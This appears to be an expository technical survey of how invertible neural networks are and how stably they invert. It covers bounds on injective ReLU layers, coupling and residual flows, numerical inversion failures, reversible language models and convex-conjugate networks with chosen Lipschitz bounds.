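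The constant μ can't exceed √A. A whole region of inputs shares the worst active set, and on that region the layer acts as a matrix, plus a constant if there are offsets, that scales some direction by √A. But μ can be smaller than √A, because two inputs in different regions can have outputs closer together than √A times the distance between the inputs. Researchers at first conjectured that μ always equals √A.

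Bruna, Szlam and LeCun gave a lower bound on μ in 2013, but Freeman and Haider note that it could be zero even for a layer with a positive μ. Puthawala and colleagues proved that μ is at least √A/√(2m) for a layer with m neurons and no offsets. Their argument follows the straight line between two inputs through every region it crosses. There can be as many as m regions, which is where the m in the bound comes from. For a layer with 8,192 neurons, the bound is √A/128. Freeman and Haider removed the dependence on m and proved

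½√A ≤ μ ≤ √A

for every injective ReLU layer, with or without offsets. For the layer with 8,192 neurons, this improves the guarantee by a factor of 64.

Their proof uses only the midpoint of the line. Let z be the midpoint between x and y, and consider a neuron that is active at z. Write p for its sum at x and q for its sum at y, including the offset. Its sum at z is (p + q)/2, which is at least zero, so p and q can't both be negative. This leaves two cases:

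- If both are at least zero, the neuron's outputs are p and q, and they differ by |p − q|.
- If only one is, say p, the outputs are p and 0, and they differ by p. Since p + q ≥ 0, p is at least −q, so 2p ≥ p − q. The outputs therefore differ by at least half of |p − q|.

The offset cancels in p − q, which equals ⟨w, x − y⟩. So every neuron active at z contributes at least ¼⟨w, x − y⟩² to the squared distance between the outputs. Adding these contributions and ignoring all other neurons gives

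‖f(x) − f(y)‖² ≥ ¼ Σ ⟨wᵢ, x − y⟩² ≥ ¼A(z)‖x − y‖².

Since A(z) is at least A, taking square roots gives μ ≥ ½√A.

An injective ReLU layer therefore always has a positive μ on the whole input space, unlike the function x³, which is injective but has μ = 0. But μ can be arbitrarily small. If a layer passes on one of its inputs only through a pair of neurons with weights 0.001 and −0.001, it is injective, but inverting it can magnify an error at least a thousandfold.

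### A line folded at a right angle

The simplest paired layer sends a number x to (ReLU(x), ReLU(−x)). Positive numbers go to the horizontal axis and negative numbers to the vertical axis, so the layer bends the number line into a right angle at zero. Two numbers with the same sign stay the same distance apart. But 1 and −1, which are 2 apart, go to (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are √2 apart.

No other pair of inputs has its distance shrunk by a larger factor. If the inputs are p and −q, with p and q both positive, they are p + q apart and their outputs are √(p² + q²) apart, which is always between (p + q)/√2 and p + q. So μ is exactly 1/√2, or about 0.71, and ν is 1. When the input has many coordinates, the same reasoning applies to each one. If a measured output has an error of at most ε, then any input that fits the measurement lies within 2√2·ε, or about 2.8ε, of the true one.

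Here √A is 1, so μ = √A/√2. Freeman and Haider show that the same ratio holds whenever the weight vectors consist of a spanning set and its negatives. The general guarantee is √A/2, so the best constant that works for every injective ReLU layer lies between 1/2 and 1/√2. In 2025 they left its exact value open but cited numerical experiments that strongly suggest 1/2.

For random layers, much less is known about the size of μ above the injectivity threshold than about the threshold itself, and Maillard and colleagues name this as an open direction. Combining Freeman and Haider's bound with an estimate inside Xie's proof gives a first answer. At an expansivity of 8, with the weights divided by √n, μ stays above a positive constant that does not depend on n, with probability approaching one as n grows. This constant is about 10⁻⁷⁶, but the estimate is crude, so the true μ is probably far larger.

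Replacing ReLU with leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative sums by a small positive slope instead of setting them to zero, avoids the width requirement. A leaky layer is injective whenever its weight matrix has full rank, so n neurons are enough. But with a slope of 0.01 and the identity matrix as weights, μ is 0.01, so inversion can magnify errors a hundredfold. Puthawala and colleagues point out that if the weights also satisfy the spanning condition for ordinary ReLU, μ has a positive lower bound that doesn't depend on the slope.

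### Several layers

A network is injective if all of its layers are. But if each ReLU layer has to double the dimension to be injective, ten layers multiply it by 1,024.

A network is injective if every layer is injective, but this condition is not necessary, because a later layer only receives vectors that the earlier layers can produce. Puthawala and colleagues give the example of an injective ReLU layer followed by a second ReLU layer whose weight matrix is the identity. The second layer is not injective on its own, since it sends all negative numbers to zero. But its inputs are never negative, so it leaves them unchanged and the network is injective.

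They also show that a network can reduce the dimension between layers and remain injective. The range of an injective ReLU network with n inputs is a bent n-dimensional surface. Projecting along a direction merges two points of the surface only if the line between them is parallel to that direction. Specifying a pair of points takes 2n numbers, so the directions between pairs form a set of at most 2n dimensions. The set of all directions in N-dimensional space has N − 1 dimensions, so if N − 1 is greater than 2n, projecting along almost any direction merges no points. Repeated projections can bring the dimension down to 2n + 1. A random matrix can do this in one step, so a network can alternate wide injective layers with random matrices and stay injective with probability one.

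The same projections show that injectivity hardly restricts what a network can approximate if its output has enough dimensions. Let f be any continuous map from n dimensions into at least 2n + 1 dimensions. Puthawala and colleagues prove that an injective ReLU network can approximate f as closely as one likes on any closed and bounded set, even if f is not injective. They first approximate f by an ordinary network F and attach the input x to its output. The map from x to (x, F(x)) is injective because its output contains x. They then project away the extra n dimensions along directions chosen so that the result stays close to F.

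The sine function between −π and π illustrates why the extra dimensions matter. A continuous injective function on an interval always rises or always falls. The sine rises by 2 between −π/2 and π/2 and falls by 1 between π/2 and π, so an injective network with a single output must be more than 1/2 away from it somewhere. With three outputs, the network

(α ReLU(x), α ReLU(−x), F(x)),

where F approximates the sine and α is a small positive number, is injective and close to (0, 0, sin x).

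However, a close approximation of a non-injective map must have a small μ. Suppose f sends two inputs at distance L from each other to the same output, and the network is always within ε of f. The network's outputs for those two inputs are at most 2ε apart, so its μ is at most 2ε/L. For the sine, which is zero at both −π and π, L is 2π and μ is at most ε/π. If ε is 0.01, inverting the network can magnify an error more than 300 times.

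Puthawala and colleagues also prove a lower bound on μ for their approximating networks, but it shrinks like the nth power of the additional approximation error they allow. With n = 10 inputs and an additional error of 0.01, that factor alone is 10⁻²⁰. Their theorem shows that injective networks are flexible, but gives no useful guarantee that one can invert them when there is noise.

### Checking a trained network

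One could check whether a single ReLU layer is injective by listing all its active sets and testing whether each one spans the space. For 20 neurons and 10 inputs, with weight vectors in general position and no offsets, there are 524,288 regions with different active sets. For 200 neurons and 100 inputs, there are about 8 × 10⁵⁹.

Froese and colleagues, who proved that the problem is coNP-complete, also found a better algorithm for layers with few inputs. It searches for an input whose active weight vectors don't span the input space. At each step it finds at most d + 1 neurons, where d is the number of inputs, at least one of which is active at any input still under consideration, and tries each in turn. Each choice adds a linearly independent weight vector, so the search is at most d steps deep and has at most about (d + 1)ᵈ branches. The number of neurons no longer appears in the exponent,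 but with 10 inputs the bound on branches is about 26 billion.

For deeper networks, *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that deciding whether a collision exists is at least as hard as deciding whether a network's output is ever positive. Given a network f with one output, the proof builds a network g that takes x and an additional number t, and returns x together with a second value. If f(x) is zero or negative, this value always increases with t, so g has no collision at that x. If f(x) is positive, the value is the same for t = f(x) and t = −f(x). So g has a collision exactly when f is positive somewhere.

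To find the greatest distance between two inputs with the same output, which is zero exactly when the network is injective, Cui and colleagues use mixed-integer programming, in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. The program contains two copies of the network, one for each input, and requires their outputs to be equal. Each neuron in each copy has a variable t that is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if not. If s is the neuron's sum, known to lie between l and u, and y is its output, the constraints are

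y ≥ 0, y ≥ s, y ≤ ut, y ≤ s − l(1 − t).

The second and fourth constraints force y to equal s when t is 1, and the first and third force y to be zero when t is 0. The constraints therefore reproduce ReLU exactly, and a standard solver can search over all combinations of active neurons without testing each one separately.

The solver searches a box around a chosen centre for two different inputs that give the same output. Repeating the search with larger and smaller boxes finds the largest box on which the network is injective.

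Cui and colleagues applied this to a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of 32 neurons and two outputs. It had learned to predict how the Van der Pol oscillator, a simple two-variable system, changes over 0.2 units of time. The solver certified that the network is injective when both variables lie between −3.082 and 3.082. This region contains all the starting points used in training, which had both variables between −3 and 3.

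They then removed between 40% and 60% of the network's weights in nine ways, and asked whether each smaller network's output still determines the original's. The largest box on which it does had a half-width between 2.65 and 4.55, depending on the smaller network. The one with a half-width of 2.65 gives the same prediction for some pairs of starting points in the training range where the original gives different predictions.

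Another of their networks imitated a numerical simulation of the Brusselator, a model of an oscillating chemical reaction. In the true system each state has only one past, but the simulation and the network can both send several states to the same next state. For a chosen state, the solver found the nearest false past, meaning a state that leads to it in the network but not in the true system. The region on which the network is injective shrank as the time step grew.

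All these networks are tiny. Cui and colleagues timed their method on networks with one hidden layer, stopping any run that passed 30 minutes, and found that running time depended more on the number of inputs than on the number of neurons. They leave more efficient methods for larger networks to future work.

A certificate of injectivity on a box also implies that μ is positive there, because a ReLU network consists of finitely many linear pieces, but it doesn't show how large μ is. For any two distinct inputs, the distance between their outputs divided by the distance between the inputs is an upper bound on μ. A recovery guarantee requires a lower bound on this ratio that holds for every pair. Even for one ReLU layer, no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate μ within a fixed factor unless P = NP, since such an estimate would be zero exactly when the layer isn't injective.

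Methods for bounding the upper constant ν are more developed, but they don't directly give bounds on μ. Luo and colleagues describe LipSDP, a 2019 method that bounds ν for a whole trained network by solving a convex optimisation problem. For ReLU, it uses the fact that the slope between any two points on the function's graph lies between 0 and 1. A slope of 0 means that a neuron gives the same output for both inputs. The slope limits alone allow this for every neuron at once, so they can't give a positive lower bound on μ. A method for μ would also have to use relations between neurons, such as the fact that two neurons with opposite weights and no offsets can't both have negative sums.

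## Architectures that are invertible by construction

Checking a trained network for injectivity takes a lot of computation, so many researchers choose an architecture that is invertible whatever weights training produces. Coupling layers change half of the coordinates at a time and have an exact formula for the inverse. Invertible residual networks change all coordinates at once but limit the size of the change, and an iterative method computes the inverse.

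### Changing half the coordinates

A coupling layer splits its input into two parts, x₁ and x₂. It copies the first part and uses it to compute a change to the second:

y₁ = x₁, y₂ = x₂ + t(x₁).

Here t can be any neural network with the right dimensions, and it doesn't have to be invertible. The output still contains x₁, so one can compute t(x₁) again and subtract it:

x₁ = y₁, x₂ = y₂ − t(y₁).

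If t(3) = 5, for example, the layer sends (3, 2) to (3, 7). The inverse computes t(3) = 5 from the unchanged 3 and subtracts it from 7 to recover 2. The next layer swaps the roles of the two parts so that both change.

Dinh, Krueger and Bengio introduced this additive coupling layer in 2014 with an image generator called NICE. Its successor RealNVP used affine coupling, which also multiplies the second part by a scale factor that is never zero:

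y₂ = s(x₁)·x₂ + t(x₁), with inverse x₂ = (y₂ − t(y₁))/s(y₁),

where the multiplication and division act on each coordinate separately. In 2018 Kingma and Dhariwal's Glow added a learned invertible matrix that mixes the colour channels at each pixel between coupling layers.

NICE, RealNVP and Glow are normalizing flows. A normalizing flow learns an invertible map f from data to vectors with a Gaussian distribution, and generates new data by drawing a Gaussian vector z and computing f⁻¹(z). Training maximizes the probability density of the data, which is

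log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det J(x)|,

where p_Z is the Gaussian density and J the Jacobian of f. A determinant in n dimensions normally takes about n³ operations. The Jacobian of a coupling layer is triangular, so its determinant is simply the product of the scale factors. *Generative Models* (2026) describes coupling layers as a restricted kind of autoregressive flow, in which each coordinate changes as a function of all the earlier ones.

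Gomez, Ren and colleagues used the same idea in 2017 to save memory. Training normally stores the hidden states of every layer in order to compute gradients. In their RevNet, each block computes

y₁ = x₁ + t(x₂), y₂ = x₂ + u(y₁),

and training recovers the earlier states when it needs them, first x₂ = y₂ − u(y₁) and then x₁ = y₁ − t(x₂). RevNet still lost information wherever it reduced the image resolution. *i-RevNet* (2018) removed these losses by moving each square of four pixels into four channels, which halves the height and width without discarding any numbers. Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues (2018), in *Invertible Residual Networks*, trained an i-RevNet that misclassified 5.6% of images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A comparable ordinary network misclassified 5.5%. Keeping all the information up to the final classifier therefore cost almost no accuracy.

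The exact inverse requires each part's update to depend only on the other part. *RevFFN* (2025), a method for fine-tuning language models, breaks this rule in its printed formulas. Its update to the first half, x₁, uses attention computed from both halves, so subtracting the update requires already knowing x₁. Recovering x₁ therefore requires solving an equation, and the formulas don't guarantee a unique solution.

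### How stable coupling layers are

An additive coupling layer preserves volume, but it can shrink distances. In two dimensions with t(x₁) = 9.9x₁, the layer sends (x₁, x₂) to (x₁, x₂ + 9.9x₁). Its determinant is 1, but its singular values are 10 and 0.1, so inversion can magnify an error tenfold. Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues prove that if t has upper Lipschitz constant T, then the layer's ν is at most 1 + T. The inverse is the same kind of layer with −t in place of t, so its Lipschitz constant is also at most 1 + T, and μ is at least 1/(1 + T). In the example, T is 9.9, so the upper bound on both Lipschitz constants is 10.9, and their true value is 10.

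Affine coupling has no such bound on the whole space. For example, the layer that sends (x₁, x₂) to (x₁, x₂e^(x₁)) maps (0, 1000) and roughly (0.001, 999), which are about 1 apart, to (0, 1000) and (0.001, 1000), which are 0.001 apart. Inversion therefore magnifies the difference about a thousandfold, and replacing 1000 with a larger number makes the factor arbitrarily large. The layer's μ is 0 even though it is a bijection with an exact inverse formula. Restricting the scale factors to values between 0.5 and 1 doesn't solve this, because the slope of y₂/s(y₁) with respect to y₁ still grows in proportion to y₂. On a bounded region, μ is positive and ν is finite.

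### Adding a small change to every coordinate

Many image classifiers are residual networks, whose blocks compute f(x) = x + g(x) for some small network g. Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues showed that such a block is invertible if the upper Lipschitz constant L of g is below 1. For any two inputs, the triangle inequality gives

‖f(x) − f(x')‖ ≥ ‖x − x'‖ − ‖g(x) − g(x')‖ ≥ (1 − L)‖x − x'‖.

Adding the two distances instead of subtracting them gives the upper bound (1 + L)‖x − x'‖. So μ ≥ 1 − L and ν ≤ 1 + L.

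To invert the block, one has to solve x + g(x) = y, which is the same as x = y − g(x). Start with the guess x⁰ = y and repeatedly compute

xᵏ⁺¹ = y − g(xᵏ).

Each step is at most L times as long as the previous one, so the guesses converge, and their limit solves the equation, whatever y is. The distance to the solution x shrinks at the same rate:

‖xᵏ⁺¹ − x‖ = ‖g(x) − g(xᵏ)‖ ≤ L‖xᵏ − x‖.

The function g(x) = −0.9x is the worst case for L = 0.9, so L alone cannot guarantee better inversion than this example allows. The block computes 0.1x, and when it is inverted for y = 1, the guesses are 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on, slowly approaching 10. Reducing the error a millionfold takes about 131 iterations, compared with 20 for L = 0.5. The block's μ is exactly 0.1, and ten copies in a row have a μ of 10⁻¹⁰, so an error of 10⁻⁷ in their output could become an error of 1,000 in the recovered input.

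The condition L < 1 is sufficient for invertibility but not necessary. An additive coupling layer also has the form x + g(x), with g(x₁, x₂) = (0, t(x₁)), and it is invertible no matter how large the Lipschitz constant of t is.

### Spectral normalisation

In Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues' image classifiers, g consists of three convolutions with nonlinear functions between them. These functions don't increase distances, so L is at most the product of the largest singular values of the three weight matrices. Spectral normalisation estimates the largest singular value of each matrix during training and rescales the matrix if the estimate exceeds a chosen number c below 1.

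The estimate comes from power iteration, which starts with a random vector v of length 1, repeatedly multiplies it by WᵀW, and rescales it to length 1 each time. This turns v towards the direction that W stretches most, so the length of Wv approaches the largest singular value. For the matrix diag(2, 1) and the starting vector (0.6, 0.8), the successive estimates 1.44, 1.92 and 1.99 approach the true value of 2.

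The estimate can be too low but never too high, so a matrix can still be too large after rescaling. With c = 0.9 and the first estimate of 1.44, the rescaled matrix would have a largest singular value of 1.25, and invertibility would no longer be guaranteed. Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues therefore computed the singular values exactly after training. All of them were below 1 in their invertible networks, and the largest in each layer was roughly c.

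With c = 0.9 for each of three matrices, L is at most about 0.73, so a block's guaranteed μ is about 0.27. Reducing the error a millionfold then takes 44 iterations. In reported experiments, 5 to 20 iterations gave reconstructions with no visible error.

The constraint reduced accuracy only slightly unless c was small. On CIFAR-10, the error rate was 6.69% without the constraint, 6.78% with c = 0.9 and 8.71% with c = 0.5. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding rates were 23.97%, 24.58% and 29.45%. The constraint also increased training time from 0.2 to 0.5 seconds per batch.

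Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues also ran the iteration on the unconstrained networks. It recovered handwritten digits but failed on CIFAR-10 images, so they concluded that the CIFAR-10 networks were not invertible. The failure alone doesn't prove this. If g(x) = 5x, for example, the block computes 6x, which is invertible, but the iteration still diverges.

### When an exact inverse fails in practice

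Rounding can make an exact inverse formula fail, as a two-dimensional example from Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues shows. An affine coupling layer copies x₁ and replaces x₂ with 0.1x₂ + 0.123456789. Applying the layer nine times to x₂ = 1 and to x₂ = 2 gives two results that are both close to 0.137 and differ by only 10⁻⁹. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers of this size are about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so the computer can store the same number for both results, and no inversion method can then tell which input was the original.

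Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues call an inverse "exploding" when the singular values of its Jacobian can become arbitrarily large. They collected bounds for the common building blocks, and these bounds translate into μ and ν as follows.

| Block | Upper bound on ν | Lower bound on μ |
|---|---|---|
| Additive coupling, where t has constant T | 1 + T | 1/(1 + T) |
| Affine coupling | none on the whole space | none on the whole space |
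| Residual block with L < 1 | 1 + L | 1 − L |
| Neural ODE run for a time τ, where the velocity has constant K | e^(Kτ) | e^(−Kτ) |
| Multiplication by an invertible matrix | largest singular value | smallest singular value |

A neural ODE moves its input along a learned velocity field for a fixed time, and running it backwards in time recovers the input. *How Generative Models Generate* (2026) treats these flows as a borderline case between single-pass flows and generators that refine their output in many steps. If a layer multiplies its input by a matrix, making that matrix orthogonal keeps the Lipschitz constants of the layer and its inverse at exactly 1. Luo and colleagues describe several ways to do this during training.

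The numerical failures are common in real networks. Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues used a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 to map images to Gaussian vectors and back. It reconstructed all CIFAR-10 images almost perfectly, but the reconstruction error was infinite for 25% of images from a collection of scenes, 37% of texture images, 39% of images from a reduced version of ImageNet and 100% of images of random noise. A Residual Flow, a normalizing flow made of invertible residual blocks, had no infinite errors on any of these collections. It was less precise on CIFAR-10, with a mean error of 0.03 compared with 0.00006 for Glow.

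Failures also occur within the training distribution. Digital images store rounded brightness values, and flows are usually trained with random noise added to fill the rounding intervals. Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues searched these intervals for versions of a training photograph that are hard to reconstruct. For two affine models of faces, they found versions that looked identical to the original but produced invalid numbers when reconstructed. The Residual Flow remained stable, but the comparison somewhat favoured it because limited memory restricted the search to five iterations of its inverse.

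Classifiers are at greater risk than flows. The logarithm of the determinant is the sum of the logarithms of the singular values, which falls without limit as any of them approaches zero. Training a flow therefore pushes very small singular values up, at least at the training data. Training a classifier has no such effect, and discarding differences within a class may help classification. An affine coupling classifier for CIFAR-10 had a smallest singular value of about 2 × 10⁻¹² and infinite reconstruction error. Its accuracy was 89.1%, close to the 89.7% of a stable additive version, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. The failed inversion would have made memory-saving training impossible, since that method computes gradients from reconstructed hidden states.

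Two remedies worked for this classifier:

- Adding a penalty on how much small random steps grow under the network and its inverse raised the smallest singular value to about 0.1. The reconstruction error fell to 0.001 and accuracy was 89.5%. Applying the penalty at every tenth training step made training 26% slower.
- Adding the flow objective with a very small weight reduced the reconstruction error to 0.0013, with an accuracy of 89.7%. A weight a hundred times larger reduced accuracy to 83.3%.

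Both remedies act only near the training data, so they give no lower bound on μ elsewhere. They are enough for memory-saving training, which inverts the network only on training examples. For flows that have to handle unfamiliar images, Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues recommend Residual Flows, whose bounds hold everywhere.

*On Uniformly Scaling Flows* (2025) reports that flows combining affine coupling with a common type of learned matrix layer repeatedly failed to train on high-dimensional data because their Jacobian determinants exploded at some inputs. Limiting the scale factors did not eliminate these failures, but they did not occur in flows whose Jacobian determinant is the same at every input.

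More precise arithmetic also helps. Adding a small number to a large one loses the small number's last digits, so subtracting the large number doesn't restore the small one exactly. *Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models* (2025) recommends using 64-bit numbers for these additions and subtractions and ordinary precision for everything else. Additive coupling can be inverted exactly with fixed-point numbers, which add and subtract without rounding, as integers do. This works however small μ is, but only if the output is stored exactly. If noise changes the output, the error in the recovered input can still reach the bound 2ε/μ.

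### One Gaussian, two clusters

An invertible network with good constants can't represent every distribution. Suppose a flow has to turn a one-dimensional Gaussian into two clusters a distance D apart, each containing nearly half of the probability, with only a small share δ between them. The points that end up between the clusters come from an interval around the middle of the Gaussian. The Gaussian's density there is about 0.4, so the interval is about 2.5δ wide. The generator f⁻¹ has to stretch it to a width of D, which requires

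ν(f⁻¹) ≥ D/(2.5δ), or equivalently μ(f) ≤ 2.5δ/D.

If D = 10 and 1% of the probability lies between the clusters, f⁻¹ must stretch some distances by a factor of 400. An error of 0.025 in the Gaussian vector can then move the generated point from one cluster to the other. If one millionth of the probability lies there, the factor is 4 million. The same bound holds in any number of dimensions. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, two regions that each have probability (1 − δ)/2 are furthest apart when they are half-spaces on either side of a flat slab, and this slab is again about 2.5δ wide.

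Deeper networks can reach such factors. Inverting a residual block with L = 0.9 stretches distances by at most a factor of 10, so a factor of 400 needs at least three blocks and a factor of 4 million at least seven. But the network's μ has to shrink accordingly. No flow can leave the gap between the clusters completely empty, because its range is the whole space. Some open set of Gaussian vectors, which has positive probability, always lands in the gap.

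Invertible maps also preserve topology. Suppose one class of points fills a disc in the plane and another fills a ring around it. A continuous invertible map of the plane can deform both, but the image of the ring still surrounds the image of the disc. No straight line can separate them, so a linear classifier applied to the result must make mistakes, however many invertible layers come before it.

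### Ways around the limits

An extra dimension solves the problem of the ring. Append a zero to each point and apply a single additive coupling layer:

(x₁, x₂, 0) → (x₁, x₂, x₁² + x₂²).

If the disc has radius 1 and the ring lies between radii 2 and 3, the third coordinate is at most 1 on the disc and at least 4 on the ring, so a plane separates them. The invertible classifiers of Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues add 13 channels of zeros to the three colour channels for a similar purpose. Leaving out the zero channels reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about two percentage points.

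The padded map is still injective, but its range is a lower-dimensional surface in the larger space, so most hidden states don't correspond to any image. The density formula for flows also doesn't apply, because the surface has zero volume in that space.

Another approach combines several invertible maps. For example, tossing a coin to decide whether to add −5 or 5 to a Gaussian number z produces two clusters, around −5 and 5. Each map is a shift with μ = ν = 1. An output no longer determines z, since either shift could have produced it, but when the clusters are far apart, one shift is nearly always much more likely than the other. In 2020, Cornish, Caterini and colleagues extended this idea with continuously indexed flows, where a random number from a continuous range selects the map. Computing the exact density then requires integrating over all possible values of that number, so training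 uses a lower bound instead.

Although each coupling layer changes only part of its input, Teshima, Ishikawa and colleagues proved in 2020 that networks of affine coupling layers and invertible matrices can approximate any sufficiently smooth invertible map on a bounded region, with the error measured on average. *Normalizing Flows with Iterative Denoising* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar guarantee for transformer-based flows if the order of the coordinates changes between blocks. These theorems don't limit the Lipschitz constants. As a flow approximates two separate clusters more closely, δ goes to zero, so the flow's μ must also go to zero.

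### Image generators in 2026

Flows fell behind other image generators for several years but have recently caught up considerably. The new ones divide an image into patches and use a transformer to transform each patch:

zₙ = (xₙ − m)/s,

where the transformer computes m and s from the earlier patches. Going from image to Gaussian vector, it can process all patches at once. The inverse xₙ = m + s·zₙ has to recover the patches one after another, because m and s depend on those already recovered.

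iTARFlow, a flow by Chen and colleagues, achieves a Fréchet inception distance of 1.68 on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, close to the 1.55 of the best diffusion model in their comparison. (Diffusion models generate images by removing noise in many steps.) At 256 by 256 pixels, iTARFlow scores 3.32 and the best diffusion model 1.38. Chen and colleagues train iTARFlow on images with added noise, because training becomes unstable if the noise is too weak. Real images lie close to a thin surface, and a flow can raise the density there almost without limit by stretching the directions that lead away from the surface. After generating a noisy image, iTARFlow removes the noise in several further steps, so the exact inverse applies to the noisy image, not the finished one.

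Requiring equal dimensions is a burden for the same reason. In *SRC-Flow*, Jiang, Bao and colleagues (2026) trained flows on image features from a pretrained network. They found that 32 directions account for 99% of the variance in these features, but a flow on the full features has to model all the other directions too. Compressing each patch's features to 32 numbers first improved the score at 256 by 256 pixels from 3.54 to 1.65, the best for any normalizing flow in their comparison. The compression is not exactly invertible, though the flow still is. *NAE* (2026) drops exact invertibility altogether and trains a separate encoder and decoder to approximately invert each other.

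Flows have also become faster. *Normalizing Trajectory Models* (2026) reports a score of 2.80 with 16 sequential steps, while an earlier flow needed 256 steps to reach 2.67. But generators that don't have to be invertible are still ahead. *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) reports 1.29 with a single step.

### Reversible language models

Language models can use reversible layers to save memory, as RevNet did for images. Gal, Eliasof and colleagues (2025), in *Reversing Large Language Models for Efficient Training and Fine-Tuning*, compute each hidden state from the previous two:

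pₗ₊₁ = pₗ₋₁ + 2h·f(pₗ), with inverse pₗ₋₁ = pₗ₊₁ − 2h·f(pₗ),

where f is an ordinary transformer block and h is a step size. On each type of graphics processor they tested, a variant of this method allowed batches nearly ten times as large. Recomputing hidden states adds 30% to 50% more computation, but the larger batches more than made up for this and doubled the training speed of a 96-layer model. For a model with 772 million parameters, the loss on held-out text was 2.62, compared with 2.70 for the standard architecture. For one with 124 million, it was slightly worse, at 2.91 compared with 2.90.

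These layers are only borderline stable. If f multiplies its input by a number λ, with hλ = 0.1, each layer stretches one combination of the two stored states by a factor of 1.105 and shrinks another by the same factor. Over 96 layers, this gives a μ of about 1/14,500. Gal and colleagues show that the forward and backward computations are both stable only if λ is purely imaginary, which means f rotates the state without stretching it. There is no reason to expect a trained transformer block to satisfy this condition exactly.

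*Reversible Foundations* (Shravan, June 2026) reports training a language model with 119 billion parameters, about 5% of them active for each token, on a single machine with eight graphics processors. Shravan credits reversible layers with making the larger models fit in memory. In a test with a 2-billion-parameter model, reversible layers raised the largest feasible batch from 8 to 32 on the same hardware. Shravan did not compare the final loss with that of a conventional model, because the conventional version didn't fit in memory.

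Shravan uses the variant by Gal and colleagues,

pₗ₊₁ = a·pₗ₋₁ + (1 − a)·pₗ + h·f(pₗ),

and reports a coefficient of 0.5, which appears to be a. If so, and ignoring f, the difference between successive states halves at every layer, so reversing a layer doubles any error in that difference. Reversing all 20 layers in one chain could magnify a rounding error about a million times. The training loss nevertheless fell to 1.78, so the reconstructed states were accurate enough for training to work.

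## Networks with chosen sensitivity bounds, and their use in control

Multiplying the bounds of many layers usually gives a much wider range for μ and ν than the true one. A designer who wants to guarantee μ ≥ 0.1 and ν ≤ 10 must then restrict every layer so tightly that the trained network uses only part of the permitted range. Newer designs set both bounds for a large nonlinear map at once. This is useful in control, because choosing an input that produces a desired output means inverting a model of the system.

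### The gradient of a strongly convex function

A function F from vectors to numbers is convex if the straight line between any two points of its graph never passes below the graph. It is α-strongly convex if F(x) − (α/2)‖x‖² is still convex, so that F curves upwards at least as much as the bowl (α/2)‖x‖². Its gradient ∇F maps vectors of n numbers to vectors of n numbers. For any two inputs, strong convexity gives

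α‖x − x'‖² ≤ ⟨∇F(x) − ∇F(x'), x − x'⟩ ≤ ‖∇F(x) − ∇F(x')‖·‖x − x'‖,

and dividing by ‖x − x'‖ shows that ∇F has μ ≥ α.

Amos, Xu and Kolter showed in 2017 how to build a network that is convex in its input y. Each hidden layer computes φ(Wz + Uy + b) from the previous layer z and the input y. W has no negative entries, and φ is convex and nondecreasing, as ReLU is. Adding (α/2)‖y‖² to the final output makes the function α-strongly convex, whatever values training gives the weights.

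Kinoshita and colleagues used such gradients in 2023 to limit posterior collapse in variational autoencoders. These models generate data by passing a short random vector, the latent code, through a decoder. An encoder estimates which codes could have produced a given example. In posterior collapse, the decoder's output hardly depends on the code, so the encoder returns the same distribution for every example. Kinoshita and colleagues put a lower bound on the decoder's μ and proved that the chosen bound controls the degree of collapse.

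As a one-dimensional example, suppose the code z has variance 1 and the decoder outputs az plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation s. The variance of z given the output is then s²/(a² + s²). If a = 0, this variance is still 1, which is complete collapse. If a ≥ 1 and s = 0.5, it is at most 0.2. But if training can also raise s to 10, it can be as high as 0.99 even with a ≥ 1, so the bound on μ helps only if it is large enough compared with the noise.

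### Adding an upper bound by convex conjugation

The gradient of a strongly convex function can still stretch distances without limit. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi obtain an upper bound by inverting such a gradient. They take an input convex network G, choose two positive numbers α and β, and define

F(y) = G(y) + ‖y‖²/(2β).

For an input x, their network searches for the vector u(x) that maximizes ⟨u, x⟩ − F(u), and outputs

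f(x) = u(x) + αx.

The maximum value, as a function of x, is called the convex conjugate of F. The gradient is zero at the maximum, so ∇F(u) = x, and u is the inverse of ∇F. Since ∇F has a lower constant of at least 1/β, its inverse stretches distances by a factor of at most β. The inverse also satisfies ⟨u(x) − u(x'), x − x'⟩ ≥ 0, so adding αx gives μ ≥ α by the same argument as before. The whole network therefore has μ ≥ α and ν ≤ α + β, whatever the weights of G.

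The network can reach or closely approach both limits. If G is zero, u(x) = βx and the network computes (α + β)x. If G is shaped like a very steep bowl, u hardly changes with x and the network computes almost exactly αx.

Inverting the network is another problem of the same kind. Given an output y, one solves u + α∇F(u) = y for u, which is the minimizer of the strongly convex function ½‖u − y‖² + αF(u). The input is then x = (y − u)/α.

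Kinoshita and Toyoizumi tested how close their network's slope can get to its upper bound. The first target was a function that equals x for negative x and x + 1 otherwise. No continuous network can reproduce the jump at zero, so a good fit has to be as steep there as the bound allows. With a bound of 50, their network's steepest slope reached 99.9% of the bound, while a network with spectral normalisation reached 32.5%. With a bound of 5, the figures were 100% and 80.1%. In another test, the target was the line y = 50x. Their network fitted it perfectly once the bound reached 50, but the spectrally normalised network needed a bound of about 100. These tests measure the tightness of the upper bound ν, but not of the lower bound μ.

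The drawback is that every forward pass has to solve an optimisation problem. Backpropagating through all the optimisation steps would take a lot of computation and memory, so Kinoshita and Toyoizumi compute gradients by differentiating the equation ∇F(u) = x at the solution. This reduces computation about tenfold and memory about a hundredfold, but a training iteration still takes roughly ten times as much computation as in an ordinary network. The optimisation also has to stop after finitely many steps. They derive an upper bound on ν that holds even then, but for μ they have only experimental evidence.

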